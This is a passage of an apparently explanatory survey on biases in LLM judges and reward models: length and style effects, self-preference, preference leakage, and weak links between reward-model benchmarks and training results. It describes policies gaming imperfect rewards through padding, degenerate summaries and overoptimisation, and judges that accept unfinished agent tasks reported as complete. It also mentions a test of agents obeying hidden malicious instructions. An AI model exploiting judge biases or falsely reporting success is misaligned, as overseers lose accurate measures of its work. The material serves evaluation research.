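Feuer and colleagues asked more generally whether judges' scores track anything besides preference. They compared how eight leading models ranked on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena, and HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
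| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only eight models. A standard 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.9 for the 0.40 and about 0.25 to 0.96 for the 0.81.

In a more informative experiment, they took the Arena-Hard answers of a Llama-3-8B model tuned with DPO, made the same kind of change to every answer, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The researchers made the answers wrong themselves by changing one important fact in each. GPT-4o mini made the other changes and was told to leave the facts alone.

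| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

It is alarming that the judge penalises a wrong fact in every answer so lightly. However, the changes differ in size as well as kind. One altered sentence in a long answer is easy to overlook, while sarcasm runs through the whole text, and most users would dislike an obnoxious assistant. The 63% for compression is harder to excuse, because the judge was instructed to treat conciseness as a virtue and not to favour longer answers.

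The judge may also have failed to notice the errors. Arena-Hard normally has the judge write its own answer first, which should help it spot mistakes, but Feuer and colleagues used a modified prompt that told it not to. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much a judge misses when it can't check an answer against its source. On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance. A judge may therefore penalise errors lightly more because it misses them than because it prefers style. Either way, a developer who tunes a model for such a judge gets little reward for accuracy.

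### Does style decide the verdict?

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
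| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They conclude that judges give style far more weight than their instructions imply. But each judge gave all its ratings and its verdict in one reply. That can produce a halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer affects every separate rating. For example, an answer's accuracy might well raise its style rating. Style was also the last criterion in the instructions, so a judge that followed that order would have rated style just before giving its verdict.

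The prompt's definition of style makes a halo effect a more likely explanation. The prompt asked for varied vocabulary and a conversational tone, and told judges to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet Feuer and colleagues describe the answers of a small tuned model that outranked GPT-4 as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Those answers must have scored well on style, because style and overall scores ranked the models identically. The "style" rating seems to have measured the judge's overall preference for an answer.

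The correlations therefore can't show that style caused the verdicts. Testing that would require rating each criterion in a separate conversation, or changing an answer's style while keeping its content. The altered answers come close to the second test, and they show a strong effect of tone and length.

### Before and after DPO

To measure the effect of tuning itself, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three datasets and then applied DPO.

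| First-stage data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by between half and almost threefold. World knowledge scores fell slightly every time, by more than the 0.5-point margin of error, and the changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from noise. Safety improved clearly for one model. The UltraChat model showed a small gain in safety, but another table in the paper puts its score after DPO at 46.8, which would make the change a small loss.

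Preference tuning did more than raise judge scores, since it also improved safety by a substantial five points. But the results show that the size of a gain on Arena-Hard is a poor guide to the size of a gain in anything else. All the runs used the same preference data and a small model, so other data might produce a better trade-off.

### The case for the judges

These benchmarks are meant to predict which answers people prefer, and they do this fairly well. A judge that favours longer and better-formatted answers may be predicting human votes correctly, because people have similar tastes. Chatbot Arena's operators later began adjusting those votes for style. AlpacaEval consists mostly of simple everyday requests, and people who make such requests may well prefer the SimPO model, so the judge could be right to favour it despite its loss in maths. Abstracts that cite judges' scores as evidence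 of better reasoning or accuracy are mistaken.

Meng and colleagues' later work with Google's Gemma 2 is good evidence for this defence. SimPO raised the 9B model's AlpacaEval score from 51.1 to 72.4, while its scores on GSM8K (87.4 to 88.0) and MMLU (72.7 to 72.2) barely changed. They had used only automatic scores during development, so they submitted the model to Chatbot Arena as a check. It rose from 36th place to 25th, the highest position of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval gain therefore reflected a real improvement, but probably exaggerated it, since AlpacaEval placed this 9B model 17 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody has established why maths performance fell in Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2.

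A high correlation with human votes doesn't show that a judge can rank similar models correctly, though. Dubois and colleagues calculated theirs across models of widely different ability, and any sensible test would put GPT-4 above a small early chatbot. Papers on DPO variants compare models that start from the same weights and differ by a few points. A correlation measured before developers start tuning for a benchmark may also weaken once they do.

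In close comparisons, the scoring rule can decide which method wins, as it did for CPO and DPO on the chat version of Mistral 7B. CPO's answers averaged 3,245 characters and DPO's 1,808. CPO won on raw AlpacaEval, by 28.8% to 24.9%, and on Arena-Hard, by 22.6% to 16.3%, but DPO won on length-controlled AlpacaEval, by 26.8% to 23.8%.

### Newer judges

The judges in these experiments are now old, and newer ones are much harder to mislead with length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges and reward models for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For the length test, a language model rewrote the worse answer to be longer and the better one to be shorter, keeping the content as similar as possible. They counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewrite. The formatting test worked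 the same way.

| Judge | Length: correct verdicts lost | Formatting: correct verdicts lost | All 12 biases: net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 21.5 points |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 51.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 4.9 points |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 2.1 points |

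The last column comes from the number of verdicts that changed from right to wrong minus the number that changed from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 of 4,504 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 changed from wrong to right. Much of what is counted as bias in the percentages is probably inconsistency on close calls.

The test may be too easy for the strongest judges. For length and formatting, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking still matched the original human one. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but also any pair in which the bias led Gemini to pick the worse answer. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the best judges of late 2026 may well do better.

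Many researchers still use small judges because they are cheap and convenient, but these judges remain weak. Fine-tuning a model for judging doesn't necessarily help. Auto-J, a 13B model trained this way, lost 73.8% of its correct verdicts in the length test. Among reward models, two recent ones from the Skywork series lost 12.5% and 15.5%, while others lost over 30%. A policy tuned against one of the latter could easily learn to pad its answers.

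*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) examines where such habits come from by having two families of 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge pairs of short stories at each stage of training. Zephyr's base model was about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a story as "better" if it was twice as long, and after DPO it was about 12 points more likely. OLMo-2 went from about 5 points less likely to choose the longer story to 11 points less likely. When asked which story was "more creative", both families increasingly favoured longer stories as training went on.

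The study used only ten story prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the wording of the question clearly mattered. Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the judges compare stories with copies in which the words were scrambled. Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned model chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better, but chose the scrambled one 87% of the time when asked which was more creative.

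## Judges related to the source of the training labels

A judge's bias toward long answers can affect any model on a leaderboard, but a judge can also favour particular models because of where their training data came from. Developers often use one company's model to write or label the training data, then use a model from the same company to grade the result.

UltraFeedback is the standard example of training labels that come from a model related to the judge. *FairJudge* (2026) cites it as a source of large-scale AI feedback for preference tuning. GPT-4 rated several models' answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Researchers turn those ratings into winners and losers for DPO, then often report a win rate from GPT-4 Turbo. The SimPO paper used both the GPT-4 labels and the GPT-4 Turbo judge in two of its four setups. Companies also use such labels. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes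 a round of DPO in which GPT-4o labelled answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose training pairs, takes both its labels and its win rates from the same list of reward models and GPT-5 judges.

When a judge is related to the source of the training labels, the training data causes metric interference. The results still have some value, and the best evidence for this comes from a project that deliberately used simulated labels and judges.

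### AlpacaFarm's simulated labellers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, asked whether researchers could develop tuning methods on cheap simulated preferences and still rank the methods as people would. They made 13 simulated annotators by varying the OpenAI model, the prompt and the examples in it. For training labels, they also flipped 25% of the choices at random, because human labellers are inconsistent. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of labels from crowdworkers.

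The table gives win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 for a 7B LLaMA model tuned with several methods, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci001 were evaluated without being trained by the team.

| System | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0 | 50.7 |
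| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |

The simulated judges' ranking of all the systems had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ranking, or 0.94 for only the systems the team had trained. The judges agreed less with people on the sizes of the gaps between systems. They put ChatGPT 15 points ahead of PPO, while people put PPO 2 points ahead. OpenAI models favouring an OpenAI model may contribute to this difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges were 8 points harsher than people on Davinci001, which is also an OpenAI model.

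The simulation failed in one important case, when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the verdicts. As methods pushed the reward model's score higher, human win rates rose and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation. The 13 noisy annotators reproduced this pattern, but with the single prompt the win rate never fell. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that much more optimisation was safe, and that best-of-1,024 sampling was far better than PPO, which human ratings contradict. Yet the prompt agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

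Dubois and colleagues think overoptimisation was absent because GPT-4 labelled consistently. On their measure of how much an annotator's choices vary, GPT-4 scored 0.1 and people 0.35. Noisy labels make a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit sooner. Adding label noise alone seemed to bring the overoptimisation back, so its absence probably had little to do with GPT-4 favouring its own preferences.

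GPT-4's labels were also useful for training. With human judges, PPO trained on them won 50% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting model and 55% for PPO trained on human labels. PPO trained on labels from the 13 noisy annotators, which imitate people more faithfully, won only 43% of the time.

### Preference leakage

AlpacaFarm's simulated judges all came from OpenAI, so it couldn't show how a rival company's judge would have scored the same models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used judges from rival companies. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the same three models compare the fine-tuned copies on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

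Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that teacher $j$ gives student $i$. The preference leakage score for a pair of students is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two teachers give student $i$, and $A_j$ is the same for student $j$. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student, 63.2%, is 16.9% above the average for that student, so the score is 18.4%. When the students are closely matched and there are no ties, the score is roughly the gap in percentage points between the two judges' verdicts, which here is 18.3.

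Both judges evaluated the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't explain the gap. Each judge ranked its own student first, so a paper could have reported either model as the winner, depending on which judge it used.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of relationship between the judge and the source of the data: the same model, inheritance (one model learned from the other) and the same model family. These are the average scores over both benchmarks for the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

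| Relationship | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o taught the student and judges it | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | GPT-4o's student taught a new student | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student | 2.8% |

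The inheritance result is the most troubling in practice because developers may not know which models generated the training data for an open model they use as a teacher.

Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher and did not vanish below any threshold. It was larger on subjective questions, such as writing, than on maths. Smaller students tended to show modestly more of it (26.8% for a 1B Llama 3 model and 23.4% for the 8B version). Much of the leakage came from surface features. In one test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did no better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time.

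Leakage doesn't always occur, even when the teacher is the judge. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students.

The score was also much lower for DPO, at 5.2%. In that experiment the student first learned from human-written answers, then wrote both answers in each pair itself, and the teachers only chose between them. So a teacher's choices seem to leak much less than the answers it writes. The 5.2% is uncertain, though, since rewording the judge's instructions moved scores in the main experiment by up to 10 points. Phi-4's pairs included answers that GPT-4o wrote as well as labels it chose. That kind of pipeline could leak more, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

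*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass from a judge to a student through scores alone. When the judge and student were the same model, the part of the score shared by judges with different traits had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the student's own probability for each answer. Training on this shared part mostly made the student's most likely answers even more likely.

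### Favouritism or good judgement?

Preference leakage extends an older worry that models favour their own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recounts that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked this self-preference to self-recognition in 2024, in three models that judged summaries. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) also found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in cases where a judge might favour its own wrong answer. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

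A strong model that prefers its own answers may simply be right. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly this can confuse the measurement. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, and no judge scored its own output, only that of a smaller or larger relative. The figures are win rates, with a tie counted as half a win:

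| Family | Own judge, for this family | Own judge, for rival families | Rival judges, for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 |

Qwen and Yi models both score 7.6 points higher with the judge from their own family than with other judges. The average gain over the four families is 6.7 points, while neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten were typically about 1 point apart. Comparing the scores a judge gives its own family with those it gives other families is misleading, because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this comparison shows a 16-point bias for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge.

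Adding human verdicts to the analysis didn't shrink the judges' estimated preference for text from their own family, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. Familiarity seems to explain much of the preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability per word to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This statistical association doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

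Newer judges vary in how much they favour their own output. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but favoured its own runs by 0.83 points after adjustment for quality, about twice the gap between first and second place. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another. The average model gained 2.6 points from grading itself, but the weakest gained 12.9. *DistressBench* (2026) found no real favouritism among three judges. Llama 4 Maverick had looked biased only because it gave every model generous scores, and it ranked itself last of 25 models.

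*PRIMEAPE* (2026) used a stricter test that subtracts both the human preference and the preference of six unrelated judges, and most related pairs still showed some bias. By contrast, Żatuchin cites a 2026 study of 20 judges comparing pairs of equally good answers, in which eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Some judges do show self-preference, but its size has to be measured for each judge.

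### Judges from another family

The simplest check is to score the same answers again with a judge from another company. Several such checks have found little bias, but most were done outside preference tuning.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. Across 2,996 runs, GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, was only 2.4 points more lenient to models from its own family. That is reassuring for this kind of verdict, but whether an agent obeyed is largely a factual matter that the judge can check in a log. The test also didn't compare models trained on GPT-4o mini's labels with models that weren't, so it provides little evidence about preference leakage.

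*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI judges to improve the prompts of an agent that runs on GPT-5.4. Those judges measured a gain of 0.069 in citation quality, while an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, measured 0.129 on the same tasks. Where the two families disagreed, the OpenAI judge was more lenient, but a judge that is lenient to both versions needn't exaggerate the difference between them. The comparison used only 12 tasks, which gives each gain a standard error of about 0.09, based on the spread of results in the full 500-task test, so it can't show that the improvement was larger under the outside judge. Prompt optimisation also leaves the model's weights unchanged, which removes the main way a student model picks up a teacher's style.

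Identical rankings from two judges can be weak evidence against self-preference bias. In *User as Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rescored every answer that Gemini 3 Flash had judged and produced the same order of systems. But Gemini had also written the answers for all of the systems, so any bias toward its own writing would have helped every system and might not have changed their order.

Two experiments are closer to preference tuning. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning with three different judges, one of them a Claude Sonnet model, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate the results. All three policies were of similar quality, so the Sonnet-trained one gained no clear advantage from a related evaluator. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small models on up to 3,800 coaching examples written by Claude.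 None of its five judges met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The test set had only 200 scenarios and no expert grades, so the study could have missed a modest bias.

The results are fairly consistent if leakage depends on what the student learns from. Leakage was large when students imitated a teacher's prose and the teacher then chose freely between answers, and small or undetectable when the teacher supplied only choices or scores. If a paper trains on UltraFeedback and reports GPT-4's verdicts, its results are likely inflated to some degree, but Li and colleagues' 23.6% is probably too high an estimate unless the student also learned from text that GPT-4 wrote.

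An outside judge can expose a serious failure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies were trained against small Qwen judges that didn't reason before answering. The policies' scores from those judges kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, fell very low.

But a judge from another company may still make the same mistakes. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models from four companies chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. He found no detectable preference for a model's own text (an estimate of 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question bears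 on its business. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-using agents, and every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete. If a policy learned to stop early and report success, switching to a judge from another model family might not reveal it.

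## Reward models that score well on benchmarks and train weaker models

A full training run against each candidate judge or reward model is usually too expensive, so developers choose one using benchmarks of how well reward models rank answers. These benchmarks can be badly misleading. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tuned the same 8B model against 17 reward models. One reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark but raised the model's average over nine tests only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another scored 49.8 and raised that average to 60.2.

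### Ranking accuracy

Such benchmarks mostly report ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{Acc}(r_\phi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K)\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[r_\phi(x,y^+) > \max_{k}\, r_\phi(x,y^-_k)\Big]$$

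Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the test set, $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, and the other $K$ answers are worse. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on RewardBench 2, which compares one correct answer with three incorrect ones.

Ranking accuracy is easy to measure because it needs only labels of which answer is better, not how good each one is. But it counts every mistake equally and uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and increasingly favors those that score highest. A mistake about the top-scoring answer can therefore determine the outcome of training, even though a mistake about answers the policy will soon stop producing has little effect. Ranking accuracy also ignores the distance between scores. Razin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model that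 gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores trains it slowly, even if it ranks them correctly.

Suppose a prompt has five possible answers, which the starting model writes equally often. Two reward models give out the same five scores in different orders:

| Answer | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 |
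| E | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each reward model ranks six of the ten pairs correctly. Reward model 1 ranks the best answer first but wrongly puts D and E above B and C. Reward model 2 puts E, the worst answer, first and ranks the other four in the correct order.

We can now tune a policy on each reward model with $\beta = 1$, using the exact solution that DPO starts from, which multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Both policies then write their top-scoring answer 64% of the time, and both average rewards rise from 2.00 to 3.45. True quality rises from 2.00 to 2.90 with reward model 1 and falls to 1.27 with reward model 2. This difference doesn't show up in either the accuracy or the reward. With a weaker KL penalty the gap grows, as true quality moves towards 4 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

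A benchmark can even give the wrong model the higher score. If its test answers don't include E, reward model 2 ranks all six remaining pairs correctly and reward model 1 only four. Answers like E are easy to leave out because ordinary models may rarely write them before tuning. For example, few test sets would contain summaries without spaces, but two policies in the 2024 reconstruction of OpenAI's summarization experiment learned to write them.

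### Gold rewards and proxy rewards

Measuring how reward models behave when a policy is optimised against them takes far more labels than people can supply cheaply. So in 2022, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the "gold" reward, instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

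The gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ take different values for each method and proxy. The $a$ term represents the early gain and the $b$ term the growing cost of overoptimisation. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

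Larger proxy reward models and more data led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" examines the hypothesis that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. If so, that loss would be enough to choose a reward model. The paper found only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

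Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested ranking accuracy more directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten 8B reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model and the others as proxies. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a rank correlation with the policy's results of 0.75 under best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

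Test pairs of a middling answer and a poor one were the best predictors for best-of-$n$, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one were the best predictors for PPO. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further, because the reward model would then be comparing good answers for more of the training.

All ten reward models started from the same Llama model and differed only in label noise. Reward models in actual use differ in many more ways, so these correlations are probably higher than they would be in practice.

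### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that no other benchmark had used. To see what the scores predict, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised fine-tuned model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then chose the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen answers scored.

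They then used 17 reward models to tune the same Tulu model with PPO. These are six of them (the last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are comparable only down the column):

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
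| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, but above a fairly low threshold its scores are a weak guide to PPO results. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had trained on data that matched the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Across all the reward models except the three weakest, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, because the highest scorers came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained the Tulu policy poorly. Other reward-model benchmarks show the same pattern.

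The top Llama-based reward model is puzzling because it was also the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers. It can evidently judge what Tulu writes at the start of training, so the trouble must come as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, as some judges do. That bias might push a Tulu policy in an unhelpful direction, but they didn't test this. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

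For each run, they report the best checkpoint over a range of settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would therefore appear at its peak, so the experiment may understate the damage a poor reward model can do.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, show such a collapse. They worked with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, are almost indistinguishable by accuracy (the RewardBench 2 figures are for pairs, so they are higher than those above). The last three rows show how often a correct choice came with the wrong reasons:

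| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| Wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| Wrong reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge that supplied the reward for tuning the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average benchmark score also rose with Qwen3-14B as judge, but it collapsed with RRM-32B.

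Lai and colleagues call a correct choice made for the wrong reasons "spurious correctness". In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and happens to use bullet points, while the other is clinical. A judge that picks the kind answer for its bullet points gets the label right, but a policy tuned on its choices may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. Using weak graders to mark answers against rubrics carries a similar risk.

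The paper's alternative to accuracy is a fidelity score, the share of items on which both the judge's choice and its reasons are right. Across all the judges used to train policies, fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' results, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. That gap depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges whose policies' scores the paper lists in full, which don't include RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still looks better, but six judges are too few to show by how much.

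Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. It agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 53 cases. Still, the fidelity score partly measures how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's, and Gemini has the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any judge in the comparison.

Optimising a judge for accuracy can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to choose correctly, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness, where the choice is right but the reasons are wrong, rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge still scored slightly higher than the one trained with the original judge (59.4 against 59.1). Rewarding the judge only when both its choice and its reasons were right raised the policy's score to 61.7. Most of these gains came from chat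 tests that use automatic judges, while scores on maths, science and code mostly fell slightly.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Shang and colleagues worked out mathematically which of a reward model's errors affect training. In the simplest case they analyse, the score $z(y)$ that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,z(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

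where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground only if its reward is above average, and it gains quickly only if the policy already writes it often. Misjudging a bad answer is therefore usually harmless if its reward stays below average, and misjudging an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect over a training run of limited length.

Some errors in a reward model can help training. Suppose that the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1, and that the starting model writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With an accurate reward, the policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. The proof covers a much simpler kind of policy than a language model.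 But when Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, giving half credit for satisfying only one could also leave the model stuck on the easier constraint.

Harm-aware accuracy forgives a reward model's wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the starting policy's average reward. To test this metric, four small language models were each tuned with 13 reward models, and another reward model stood in for true quality when measuring the gains. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted these gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

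One possible reason is that harm-aware accuracy doesn't penalize harmless errors but counts all others equally. In the five-answer example, it would still give both reward models 60%, because the answers that each one overrates score at or above the starting average of 2.

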